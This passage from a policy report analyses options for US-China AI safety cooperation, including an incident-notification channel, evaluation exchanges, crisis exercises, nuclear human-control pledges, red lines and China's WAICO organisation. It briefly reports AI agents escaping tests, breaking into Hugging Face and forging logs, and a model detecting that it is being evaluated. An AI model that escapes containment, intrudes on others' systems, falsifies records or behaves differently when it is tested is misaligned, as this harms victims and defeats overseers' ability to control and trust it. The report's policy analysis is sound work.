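Officials from both countries should know each other before a crisis. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, propose regular meetings modelled on the agreement under which the two militaries discuss safety at sea. Officials would agree on definitions, exchange routine information, write the notification procedure and review incidents afterwards. According to IAPS, the maritime talks have lasted because they are regular and narrow and both sides find them somewhat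 useful. However, China cancelled them along with other dialogues in 2022, so a regular schedule does less to protect talks from a political dispute than from neglect.

Nuclear centres also have an advantage that an AI channel would lack. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, notes that governments own their missiles and know when they move them, whereas companies own the most capable AI models. Some recent incidents became known only because the companies disclosed them. She considers an AI centre pointless unless governments also regulate the companies. Elmgren and Koh accept that reporting inside both countries is weak, but think fixing it first would take too long. They are right that the governments can open the channel now, but as long as companies are allowed to conceal accidents, Beijing won't be able to tell whether any happened during a month without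 messages.

The channel does well on most of the four tests. A government that reports its own accident lowers the risk of retaliation, even if its rival never reports anything, and it can do so without revealing much about its technology. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS similarly argues in Lim and Kok (2026), *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, that the mechanism requires no strategic trust, only an admission that both countries are vulnerable.

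The most damaging form of cheating would be for a government to attack on purpose and then blame a runaway agent. A true account of an accident might also be disbelieved, as in the Thailand exercise. The governments should therefore agree that a notice does not oblige the recipient to hold back. The notice would still give the recipient a second possible explanation and some facts to check.

### A trial run with the Hugging Face break-in

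The United States and China had no channel for notifying each other of AI incidents in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Applying a notification procedure to that incident shows where the procedure would work and where it would stall. *Incident reporting*, an undated proposal, gives sample terms, including a 48-hour limit. That is too slow for software that can act in minutes, so the procedure used here adds a short notice on the first day.

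1. OpenAI or Hugging Face tells CAISI that agents have left a test and entered another company's systems. Neither company would have to do this under the present voluntary arrangements.
2. CAISI judges how serious the incident is and whether the agents could reach computers abroad. The State Department decides whether to notify Beijing.
3. On the first day, the State Department sends a few lines to the foreign ministry and the CAC. It reports that an American company's agents are acting without authorisation, that the American government did not order the attack, and whether anyone has contained them. It names a contact and lists signs that Chinese network operators can look for.
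4. Within 48 hours, it sends a summary with a model card (the developer's short description of the model), the nature of the failure, the state of containment, the damage and the next steps.
5. The Chinese side acknowledges the notice, checks its own networks and reports any sign of the agents.
6. At the next regular meeting, technical staff from both countries review what happened.

The Americans would withhold the model's weights, the design of the test, details of how the agents got out, data about Hugging Face's users and anything their intelligence agencies had learned. They would also withhold details of any software flaw the agents had used, at least until someone fixed it. This would leave Chinese operators unable to guard against the flaw in the meantime. Software companies publish the details of a flaw once a repair is ready, and the governments could do the same.

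The procedure would most likely stall at the State Department's decision. An official could argue that the incident began as a test, that the victim was a private company, and that no infrastructure had failed. One of the triggers in *Incident reporting* is a disruption of critical infrastructure that lasts over an hour, which the break-in would probably not have met. On the scale by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, the forged logs point to level 4. Beijing would also have had a fair reason to ask for a notice, because Chinese laboratories distribute many of their open-weight models through Hugging Face and would want to know whether the agents had altered any files.

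Chinese officials would have the same doubts. When MiniMax's M4 escaped from its test environment, it attacked only the company's own infrastructure, so they could reasonably have said that the incident didn't cross a border, even though American officials would have wanted to know about it.

### Exchanging evaluation methods

Bessent wants the two countries to share ways of testing models before release. But a method for finding a dangerous ability can resemble a method for creating one. To learn whether a model can design a new pathogen, a tester has to get it to perform as well as it can, and a developer can use the same techniques to improve the model.

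Sheehan illustrates the trade-off with a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. He thinks Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. The numbers are only an illustration, but they can be turned into a rough rule. Let A be the harm a country expects from its rival's AI accidents, and S the harm it expects from its rival's AI strength. If both change in proportion, sharing the technique pays when

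0.25 × A > 0.02 × S, or A > 0.08 × S.

An American official should then share it if he is more than 8 percent as worried about Chinese accidents as he is about Chinese strength. He should never share anything if he expects no harm from Chinese accidents, and should share a lot if he fears runaway agents above all.

The rule is inexact because nobody can measure whether a model is "25 percent safer". A safer model is also easier to sell and to put into a weapon, so the rival may gain more than 2 percent. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and developers train it to give answers that people prefer. Researchers developed this method partly for safety, but it also made chatbots far more useful.

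*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four ways joint safety research could backfire. Joint research could make dangerous AI more capable everywhere, help a rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or give a partner the chance to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. The paper then assesses how far each danger applies to four areas of research.

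| Area | Example | Main worry | Their judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification | Proving how much computing power a training run used | Inspectors learn about a data centre's security; a back door lets one side fake compliance | Less difficult |
| Protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Countries bend the standard to their own advantage | Less difficult |
| Infrastructure | A shared cluster of computers for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger models, or tampers with it | More difficult |
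| Evaluations | Joint tests of a model's hacking ability | Tests reveal secrets and ways to get more out of a model | More difficult |

Their clearest example of leakage is the instruction to "think step by step", which began as a way to get better answers from a model. It is useful in tests, and developers later built it into some products. A good test can also make it easier for a rival laboratory to develop a dangerous ability, because the laboratory can use the test to measure its progress. Testers may also need to know how a national power grid works to find out whether a model could attack it.

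Bucknall and colleagues based these judgements on reasoning about risk, not on trials, and did not compare the benefits. The judgements still weigh against exchanging testing methods early, as Bessent wants to do. The incident channel needs shared definitions, which are in the less difficult group, so the two sides could sensibly start with those, as Chinese state media proposed in October.

Some parts of evaluation are also fairly safe to share. Bucknall and colleagues mention methods for making tests more reliable, and general testing software such as Britain's Inspect. One good subject would be how to tell when a model has detected that it is being tested. Concordia found this problem in DeepSeek's V4 Pro, and American laboratories face it too. A better method would help both countries judge their own results without teaching either how to build a weapon. If a technical exchange looks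 too risky, Sheehan suggests discussing only the broader approach to testing.

Checking would be easier for the United States than for China. CAISI can download an open-weight Chinese model and test it without permission, but Chinese testers cannot do that with a closed American one. Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a system to assess its safety, but people in Washington tend to interpret this as a request for American technology. The suspicion has grown since September 8, when three American agencies accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. China called the charge groundless. A Chinese team sending thousands of test questions to an American model would look much like a team copying it. MacCarthy and Schonander recommend keeping access to American models off the agenda entirely.

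### Chinese conditions

Cai Cuihong of Fudan University accepts exchanges on evaluation and red-teaming on three conditions, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. The exchanges must be reciprocal, so that China does not simply join an American system for assessing risk. They must stay within high-risk subjects such as cyberattacks, loss of control and nuclear command, and must not become an excuse to restrict open-source models, scientific exchange or the movement of talented people. They must also remain open to developing countries.

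The two countries can easily grant reciprocity if each tests its own models and they compare methods. The limits on subject matter will cause more trouble, because the US government already treats Chinese open models as a security problem. Openness conflicts with the IAPS advice to keep the incident channel bilateral, though the two governments could keep the channel to themselves and publish its definitions.

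Xiao Qian, Cai's counterpart at Tsinghua CISS, is more concerned with the conditions for dialogue. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), she proposes a technical working group that meets regularly, in a third country if necessary, so that researchers need not worry about losing the right to travel. She asks both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue. She also criticises Beijing for not having published clear objectives and for having left the agenda largely to the Americans.

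In November, Washington ignored her advice about timing and tightened chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen summit. The presidents met anyway, so a meeting can go ahead even when this condition is not met. But no separate round of AI talks seems to have followed, and governments can cancel a working group of scientists more easily than a summit.

### Rehearsing a crisis

In May, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, Xiao also suggested joint or parallel exercises on AI risks. In a joint exercise, officials from both countries work through an invented incident together. In a parallel one, each government runs the same scenario at home, and the two later compare selected results. The Brookings–Tsinghua group has tried the joint form with scholars, but officials could learn more about their own procedures by taking part themselves.

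The American side could also learn from an exercise about loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology, where Tkeshelashvili and colleagues work, ran two exercises that included elements of a loss-of-control incident, and the players knew too little about what such an incident could lead to. An exercise would also show how long a Chinese duty officer needs to get permission to answer a notice. If it takes two days, the governments can write simpler rules before a real incident occurs.

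Exercises need almost no verification, and a country learns from its own mistakes in them even if its rival takes part half-heartedly. The country risks showing its rival how it would react and at what point it would retaliate. Parallel exercises reduce that risk because each side chooses what to report. They would suit the staff of the incident channel, who could start with something routine, such as a monthly test message and one simulated accident a year.

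### Keeping dangerous models from criminals and terrorists

Xiao considers misuse by non-state actors the most promising area for early cooperation, starting with cyberattacks and biology. Bessent also wanted this in May. The two governments' wording has also become more similar. *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (Lonergan 2026) quotes a Chinese account of the September summit that includes a proposal to "jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI".

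In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. As Bucknall and colleagues explain, the early locks were simple enough to describe without revealing anything about the weapons, and Americans were safer if Soviet officers couldn't fire without orders. Standards for protecting model weights could work in the same way. The United States and China would each keep the details of their defences secret, and both would benefit if models in either country were harder to steal.

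Cooperation on biological weapons looks easier than cooperation on hacking. Neither government wants a third party to have a biological weapon, and the Asia Society thinks nuclear, biological and chemical risks may offer the most workable early agenda. The United States already has experience in this area, because its nuclear security agency has tested Anthropic's models in a top-secret setting since 2024. Hacking is harder because each government regards the other as a leading attacker, and talks about stopping criminals soon touch on the tools that both states use.

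However, theft is a minor route to powerful models as long as companies publish the weights. Cai does not want security to become a reason for restricting open-source models, and MacCarthy and Schonander would leave open-source policy out of the talks. The two sensibly want to keep a dispute out of a fragile dialogue, but discussions about keeping models away from criminals would then exclude the models that criminals can download for free.

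This measure holds up only moderately well if a partner cheats, because a country gains something by securing its own models, but one careless release elsewhere can undo much of that gain. A release of weights is at least easy to detect, unlike a theft. The most useful first step might be for the two governments to discuss privately how each decides that a model is too dangerous to publish. China's commerce ministry may have to make that judgment under its draft export list.

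### Building on the nuclear statement

Sun proposes extending the 2024 promise of human control over nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, taking it to the United Nations, and adding operational detail.

The horizontal extension would require little and add little, since Britain and France made a similar promise with the United States in 2022 and only Russia's agreement would be new. Russia's agreement would still be worth having, because Russia has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that agreements covering both AI and nuclear weapons may have better prospects than other agreements on either subject. The institute, at the University of Pennsylvania, is starting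 a project to look for such agreements, so its suggestion is partly a hope.

Operational detail would matter more. The presidents' sentence does not specify how much time a commander must have, or whether an AI system may be the only source of a missile warning. According to AsiaOne, Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University wants a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the term for very different degrees of autonomy. Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute sees signs that both are integrating AI more deeply into nuclear systems, which makes the need for such detail more pressing.

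*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that agreements to limit AI in nuclear forces are unlikely, because compliance would be very hard to verify even with highly intrusive inspections. A country could change its software after inspectors leave, which makes limits on AI harder to check than limits on missile numbers. The article instead proposes that each country reduce the risks of its own systems. Uses are less risky when their consequences are small, there is time for human review, the criteria for success are clear, and operators can isolate the system if it fails.

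The governments could discuss such criteria without describing their command systems. A country that followed the criteria would be safer even if its rival did not, since its own computers would be less likely to start a war by mistake. Both governments also have offices suited to these talks. China's foreign ministry handles AI in its arms control department, and the State Department has an arms control bureau, although responsibility for AI and national security is more scattered in Washington.

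### Agreed red lines

Experts in both countries have proposed red lines for AI, but governments would have to decide what counts as a breach. Melanie Sisson of Brookings proposes that only humans should have the authority to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or vital infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from attacking nuclear command systems on its own and add protections for energy, finance and healthcare. Xiao suggests voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities.

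These lines are attractive because neither country should want a machine to begin a nuclear crisis. A country that observes them gains some protection from its own accidents, even if the other country doesn't observe them. In a war, though, it might have to accept that its automated attacks would be slower than its rival's.

The proposals also differ in how easily a victim could know that the other side had broken them. Engineers who find an intruder in a nuclear command network can seldom tell whether a person or a program chose the target. If the rule forbids only machine decisions, the attacker can always say that an officer gave the order. A ban on all intrusions would be easier to judge, because the victim would not need to know who or what chose the target. But it would require both militaries to give up attacks they probably want to keep as an option. Reports of Chinese operations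 against American infrastructure also make a promise not to attack power grids hard to believe.

Red lines for companies, such as a ban on models that copy themselves without permission, would require the governments to have testers who could find a breach and officials who could punish one. Neither government has given an agency the job of deciding whether a model has crossed a line. DeepSeek has already adopted some lines from the Shanghai framework, but its own committee makes that decision.

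### Verified limits on training or deployment

Under the most ambitious proposals, both countries would cap the computing power used in a training run, or keep certain models out of use, and each would let the other verify that it had complied. These proposals would address the fear that a cautious country will fall behind a reckless one. But they do worst on the four tests, because a country that honours a limit while its rival cheats loses ground in a technology that both consider decisive.

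To check a limit on training, governments would need to know where advanced chips are and how they are being used. Bucknall and colleagues describe devices that could report how a chip is used, but consider the methods immature. The devices would have to resist tampering, or governments would need backup checks such as spot inspections of chip shipments. Inspectors inside a data centre might learn how it is protected. Limits on deployment are even harder to check because a copy of a model's weights is easy to hide, and they no longer work once a company has published the weights.

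Ruhl suggested a weaker version in 2024, in which each government would notify the other of major training runs, much as Washington and Moscow had agreed to announce missile launches. An executive order then required American companies to report such runs to their own government, but Trump has since rescinded it. Washington now has no general power to collect the information it would be offering.

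Joint research on verifying limits on AI has better prospects than the limits themselves. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists tested ways to verify nuclear agreements together, and their results helped later arms control. Chinese and American engineers could do the same for claims about AI, for example by developing a method to confirm that a company trained a model on a particular set of data. To prevent either side from planting a back door, they could publish the designs and reward outsiders who found flaws. The research would commit neither country to a limit, but it would take years, so a government that suddenly wanted an agreement with inspections would have to wait if the work had not already been done.

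The table ranks the measures by their prospects over the next year or two. Verified limits might come first if it ranked the measures by how much danger they would remove.

| Rank and measure | Gain if the other cheats? | Leaks capability? | Can compliance be checked? | Agencies able to run it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Incident channel | Yes, less risk of retaliation | Little | Partly; silence is hard to interpret | Nearly; nobody has named the staff |
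| 2. Parallel crisis exercises | Yes, each learns from its own errors | Little | Little to check | Yes, once the channel has staff |
| 3. Exchange of general evaluation methods | Yes, if the rival's models become safer | Little for test reliability, much for hacking or biology | Open models yes, closed models hardly | CAISI, with no clear Chinese counterpart |
| 4. Extended nuclear statement | Yes, fewer errors of one's own | None from more signatories, some from detail | No | Yes, mainly arms control offices |
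| 5. Keeping models from non-state actors | Partly; one release can undo it | Some | Releases yes, thefts hardly | Several, none clearly in charge |
| 6. Agreed red lines | Partly, at some military cost | Little | Rarely, if only machine decisions are banned | No agency has the job |
| 7. Verified limits | No | Yes, through inspections | Not yet | No |

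## China's multilateral proposals and the United Nations

The United States and China could begin any of the measures ranked above without another country's agreement. China's official position, however, is that AI rules should come from the United Nations, with every country taking part, and Chinese leaders have made several proposals to that effect since 2023. All of them mention safety, but they usually give more space to developing countries' access to technology. The only proposal that has become a treaty has no known safety programme.

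### From Bletchley to the Action Plan

In November 2023, China, the United States, 26 other countries and the European Union signed the Bletchley Declaration at an AI safety summit in England. The signatories warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", and attributed part of the danger to problems with control and "alignment with human intent". They promised to identify and study shared risks, but accepted no obligation to test models or report accidents.

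The Chinese government accepted language about misaligned AI well before Xi spoke of loss of control. This is only modest evidence of concern, because Britain hosted the summit and led the drafting. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi had announced two weeks earlier, is a better guide to what Chinese officials write when they do the drafting. They wanted testing based on levels of risk, joint action against misuse by terrorists and criminals, and AI that always remains under human control, a formula Xi repeated almost three years later, in 2026. They also wanted respect for national sovereignty, a larger voice for developing countries and an end to technological monopolies. China (2025) submitted the Initiative to a United Nations commission on science and technology two years after announcing it, so it remains official policy.

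The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 has the most detailed safety clauses. Concordia AI picked out the safety proposals from the plan's 13. Under these, countries would build shared platforms for safety tests and recognise each other's results. They would also exchange information about threats, prepare for emergencies, make misuse traceable and write safety guidelines for open-source developers. Recognising each other's tests goes further than Bessent's offer to swap best practices, because a government that recognises a foreign test has to rely on it.

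The organisers of the World AI Conference issued the plan in the conference's name, and no Chinese ministry publicly took responsibility for carrying it out. Concordia AI therefore doubted that the plan would have much practical effect. More than a year later, no shared testing platform appears to exist.

| Text | Safety | Development and access | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Initiative, October 2023 | Tests by level of risk, human control, action against terrorist misuse | Sovereignty, a voice for developing countries, no technological monopolies | Political proposal |
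| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Catastrophic harm from frontier models, shared research on risk | Brief mention of help for developing countries | Political declaration |
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, July 2025 | Mutually recognised tests, threat information, emergency response | Innovation, infrastructure, support for the Global South | Conference document |
| WAICO agreement, July 2026 | General aim of safe and trustworthy AI | Training, technology, industrial cooperation, open source | Treaty, with no known safety duties |

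### WAICO as it stands

Premier Li Qiang proposed a global AI cooperation organisation at the same 2025 conference. By June 2026 the government was inviting all countries to join, according to Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026). Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on July 16, 2026, the day before Xi's keynote.

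Eight more countries soon joined. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) lists 37 members as of August: 16 in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe (Belarus, Serbia and Georgia). By November there were 38. None of the 37 is a major Western democracy. India, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which have expertise or money that would help a new AI body, are also missing. A Chinese government-linked centre estimates that the members account for nearly half the world's land and people, but well over a third of those people live in China.

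China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter, but it is outside the UN system (Caixin Global, 2026). Its Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can set up working groups and admit non-member states and intergovernmental organisations as observers, so the United States could in principle attend without joining.

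In August the members had still not settled who would lead the organisation. No budget appears to be public. On November 6 the standing committee of China's legislature ratified the agreement, making China the first member to do so. In a Xinhua report three days later, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun still spoke of the work of setting up the organisation.

Ratification gives the agreement more legal weight than anything China and the United States have told each other about AI. But SESEC lists the members' three work priorities as training people and sharing technology, matching countries that need AI with suppliers, and supporting the United Nations. The list does not include testing models for dangerous abilities or reporting accidents. Guo said in November that WAICO would concentrate on practical cooperation and capacity building for the Global South.

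Safety work is most likely to start with technical standards. RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), from a communications body of former Soviet states, lists harmonising standards and making systems work together among WAICO's functions. India's World, a foreign affairs magazine, gives a similar list. Some standards would be safety measures, such as a common rule for how an agent identifies itself on a foreign network and how its owner can stop it, but a common format that makes Chinese models easier to install would mostly help Chinese companies.

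The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) released an initiative on the global governance of AI agents around the time of the July conference. Samm Sacks of New America, writing for DigiChina, heard participants at the conference ask which standards should apply when agents from different countries deal with each other. Costigan noted that a section of the CAC's initiative is devoted to "respecting diverse governance models", which would make it harder to agree on a single strict rule.

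### Who gains from WAICO

UN Secretary-General António Guterres made the case for WAICO as a channel for countries left out elsewhere. He told the Shanghai conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He called the organisation a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 Initiative. An Asian diplomat quoted in TNW's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026) said China had been making progress in Southeast Asia by helping countries build their AI skills.

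China's help to developing countries is real but modest. *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (Ng and Chan, 2026) reported that Xi promised them 5,000 training places over five years, and promised 30 countries access to a Chinese AI system for weather warnings. If 100 countries shared the training places equally, each would get ten a year. China had already been running such courses, including one at Tsinghua University in May 2025 that officials from 35 developing countries attended. That month, a UN "Group of Friends" on the subject, which China and Zambia founded in 2024, drew more than 70 countries and international organisations to a meeting.

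Others see WAICO mainly as a way to spread Chinese technology and influence. Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) links the organisation closely to the popularity of Chinese open-weight models, which give Beijing's diplomacy much of its appeal. Alibaba's Qwen models alone have been downloaded nearly a billion times. Schaefer told DigiChina that WAICO was a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to push developing countries towards Chinese AI. She added that China's earlier attempts at technology organisations had not gone especially well, and that she wanted to see a broader range of members before she had confidence in this one.

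Michael Caster of the human rights organisation ARTICLE 19 worries more about political norms than market share. In CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert views from a Slovak think tank, he argues that training officials and setting standards gradually changes what governments consider normal. Members could then defend state control of information in more influential forums. Veronika Blablová of CEIAS is less sure that WAICO is about norms. It seems to her mostly a new way to organise what China was already doing with individual countries, and she expects Chinese standards to spread more through the models than through documents.

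These accounts are compatible, since a course in Shanghai can teach a Senegalese official something useful and also leave her more familiar with Qwen than with GPT. WAICO's finances and the Council's decisions will be better evidence of WAICO's purpose than its charter, especially if the Council has to choose between a Chinese supplier and a cheaper or safer foreign one.

The spread of Chinese models could help AI safety by making WAICO's members customers of Chinese developers. Blablová thinks WAICO could make AI safer worldwide by encouraging stricter testing of the models its members use. Before using a Chinese model in a hospital or tax office, the thirty-seven member governments could ask its developer for an outside assessment like the one DeepSeek bought from Concordia AI, though there is no public sign that any has done so. China might restrict the supply of models, since officials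 have discussed limiting foreign access to the weights of its best ones. Members that joined for cheap open models would then have less reason to stay.

### The scientific panel and the Global Dialogue

In 2024, the Biden administration and China each backed the other's AI resolution in the UN General Assembly. The Assembly later planned two new bodies, a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI Governance, and set their terms in Resolution 79/325 in August 2025. China's Action Plan had urged other governments to start both quickly.

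American policy had changed by the time the Assembly voted on the panel's 40 members in February 2026. The Assembly overwhelmingly approved the list over strong US objections, according to LexisNexis' *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). In July the panel published a preliminary report, promising in its summary an assessment without undue optimism or pessimism. The report came almost eleven months after the resolution, which is a long time in a field where the best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about three months.

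The Global Dialogue met the same month. The Americans argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while the Chinese presented their cheap open-source models as a public good that could reduce inequality. Both arguments concern who gets to develop and use AI, and neither would help a government deal with an AI agent that escaped human control.

### The Security Council in September 2026

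On September 22, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Roytburg described a Security Council meeting held the next day, where the heads of two American AI companies asked the Council for shared rules.

Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed three steps. Governments would first agree on something every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and finally set up a global alert system. The order is debatable, because an alert system needs little verification and could come first.

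Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared incident reports. He said OpenAI had slowed its own development before and would do so again. His statement weakens the usual industry argument that competition makes slowing down impossible, although a company that slows down voluntarily can speed up again whenever it chooses.

Yoshua Bengio, who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel, wanted AI that "demonstrably remains under our control", which would require developers to prove that control to somebody else. Pakistan's foreign minister also put human control first, but he warned that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology", an indirect reference to American chip controls. Xi had made almost the same complaint in Shanghai, and Pakistan is a founding member of WAICO.

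Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, told the Council that the greater danger was control of powerful AI by a few companies and countries. He cited his company's reliance on a Chinese open model during the July attack. Roytburg adds that a few rich companies could most easily afford the extensive testing Amodei and Altman want. This gives smaller developers a reason to distrust the testing proposal, even if the two men's fear of dangerous models is sincere.

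Roytburg also noted that Xi's words at the White House the next day, about keeping AI "always under human control", closely resembled the speeches in the Council. Xi's language goes back to his 2023 Initiative, so he had hardly borrowed it from those speeches, but it let him appear in Washington as the leader who agreed with the scientists.

### The testing network and smaller openings

Government testers meet separately in the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which held its first meeting in San Francisco in November 2024 with ten members: Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China was not a member, and CnAISDA did not yet exist. In December 2025, when the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, China had still not joined.

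A Chinese seat would probably do most for safety in this network, because its members compare how they test models. The risk of teaching a rival and the weak powers of China's association, CnAISDA, are obstacles here, as they are in bilateral exchanges. At the 2025 Shanghai conference, an official of the state planning commission confirmed that institutions had set up CnAISDA with government support, so foreigners can at least treat it as more than a private group. Kenya belongs to both the network and WAICO, so it could pass a testing method from one to the other without American and Chinese officials having to meet, if the network's members allowed it.

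Britain and China held their first government dialogue on AI in Beijing on May 20, 2025. The head of the Chinese foreign ministry's arms control department led China's delegation, which included the Cyberspace Administration of China and three economic and technical ministries. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21* found few details in the Chinese summary, which mentioned "healthy, safe, and orderly development", help for developing countries and further exchanges. Britain had not published a summary when the newsletter came out. The two governments announced no joint safety project, so the main result was that they had talked while the dialogue between China and the United States was stalled.

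In 2026, China chaired APEC, a group of 21 Pacific economies that includes the United States. It could have used the position to propose a common form for reporting AI incidents or a shared testing standard, but the AI news from the November summit in Shenzhen came from Trump and Xi's bilateral meeting.

More than 200 prominent AI researchers and former heads of state pressed the UN to do more in September 2025, when they signed the Call for AI Red Lines. It asks governments to agree on binding limits by the end of 2026. With weeks left, governments are far from agreement. Lu nevertheless thinks the signatories are among the people Chinese leaders now want to convince.

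A proposal from November 2025 has closer ties to Chinese officials. About 40 experts, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of the University of Cambridge, wrote it for the World Internet Conference, which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) organises. It called for a UN-centred system with shared tests, cross-border warnings and emergency rules under which countries would suspend dangerous experiments and halt the use of a model. No Chinese leader has publicly proposed anything as strong. The newsletter AI Safety in China said the report might influence the CAC, but noted that official summaries of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI.

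The same newsletter reports that China took a smaller step by holding a workshop on AI and chemical safety with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the chemical weapons treaty. A treaty body already has inspectors, members and a budget, so it can address one narrow risk without waiting for a general agreement on AI.

### What a wider forum could add

The bilateral channel carries warnings only between the United States and China, and involving other countries can fill that gap. A notice from Washington to Beijing would not have helped Germany or Australia when OpenAI's systems intruded on computers there in 2026. Countries without a frontier laboratory will also run powerful open-weight models, and their police and network operators will often be the first to notice misuse.

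Biology is the best candidate for a UN measure, because someone could work with an AI-designed pathogen in any country that has a suitable laboratory. Xiao Xi, a dean at Jilin University, wants the UN to lead on AI and biosafety, and points out that the Biological Weapons Convention has no binding verification system. American opposition is weaker on this issue than Trump's speech suggests. AI Safety in China noted in late 2025 that Trump and Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, had both supported using AI to help verify the convention.

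A wider forum can achieve little on frontier models unless Washington and Beijing both want it. Either can veto a Security Council resolution. The General Assembly can outvote the United States, as it did over the panel, but it cannot order OpenAI or DeepSeek to do anything. A strict WAICO rule would apply to Chinese laboratories but not to American ones.

Including more countries also brings other disputes into the negotiations. The bilateral talks cover tariffs and soybeans as well as AI, while UN discussions of AI also take up the right to buy technology. Any safety text that satisfied both China and Pakistan would probably include a sentence against export controls, and American diplomats might reject the whole text because of it.

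If the United States refuses to take part, other governments will still discuss what counts as an AI incident or as human control, but with less American influence on the outcome. Other countries may lose more than the United States does, because a UN alert system without American reports would miss many accidents at the companies with the most capable models, including the kind that caused the best-known incidents of 2026.

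American refusal also makes it harder to judge whether China is sincere, because Chinese officials can call for mutually recognised tests and shared warnings at almost no risk while they expect Washington to say no. If the Americans accepted one of those clauses and asked for a starting date, the CAC would have to decide whether to show foreign testers how Chinese models had performed. A government that was not sincere would find sharing those results much harder than submitting the 2023 Initiative to another UN commission.

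## Whether safety talks lead to wider cooperation

Many supporters of AI talks between China and the United States hope for more than a channel for discussing incidents. They expect small agreements to make larger ones possible, perhaps including limits on how fast either country develops AI. Sceptics think Beijing will attend the meetings but refuse such limits. Much of the disagreement is about what each government believes it would lose by being careful when the other is not.

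### The gateway argument

Optimists think narrow talks give officials contacts and a shared vocabulary, which let them discuss subjects that used to be too sensitive. In their view, the resulting agreements then spread to more issues and more countries.

Xiao of Tsinghua CISS would start with emergency contact points, which she thinks could "evolve into more institutionalized crisis communication mechanisms". She also suggests cooperating on protecting children and on AI's effects on jobs and education, because these may be the least sensitive subjects and would let both governments show goodwill. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Lim and Kok that "the substance will come only after mutual trust is built", and that later meetings could cover distillation and AI weapons. In *Before the first AI crisis*, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) want the two governments to develop "a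 habit of talking" while there is no crisis.

Other proposals are less ambitious. MacCarthy and Schonander would consider red lines and limits on releases only after gradual contact has restored some trust. They think the talks might eventually grow into a network of specialised officials from many countries. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants the two governments to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying compliance. It calls this "option value" because the groundwork would be ready if leaders suddenly wanted a limit, though neither country would have committed to one.

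McGuire, who led policy on AI and China in Biden's National Security Council, doubts that any number of meetings will change what Beijing wants. Even so, he agrees in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that a dialogue could build relationships and "lay the foundation for substantive negotiations".

All three claims together are less likely to hold than any one of them. If each had a 60 percent chance of holding once the one before it had held (an invented figure), all three would hold only about 22 percent of the time. Someone could therefore find every step plausible and still expect the process to stop short of a wider agreement. An incident channel is useful even if nothing follows from it, so these low odds are no reason to skip the talks.

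Presenting safety talks as a "gateway" to wider cooperation can also discourage them, because a government that expects narrow talks to lead to limits it dislikes has a reason to avoid them. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) highlights Bessent's remark that the United States would put "U.S. best practices and U.S. values" into AI and then "roll those out to the world". According to McGuire, leading Chinese military strategists describe arms control as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages, and believe that Soviet concessions to Washington contributed to the Soviet Union's decline. A reader of those strategists would have reason to be wary of safety talks that are meant to lead to wider cooperation.

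### What arms-control history shows

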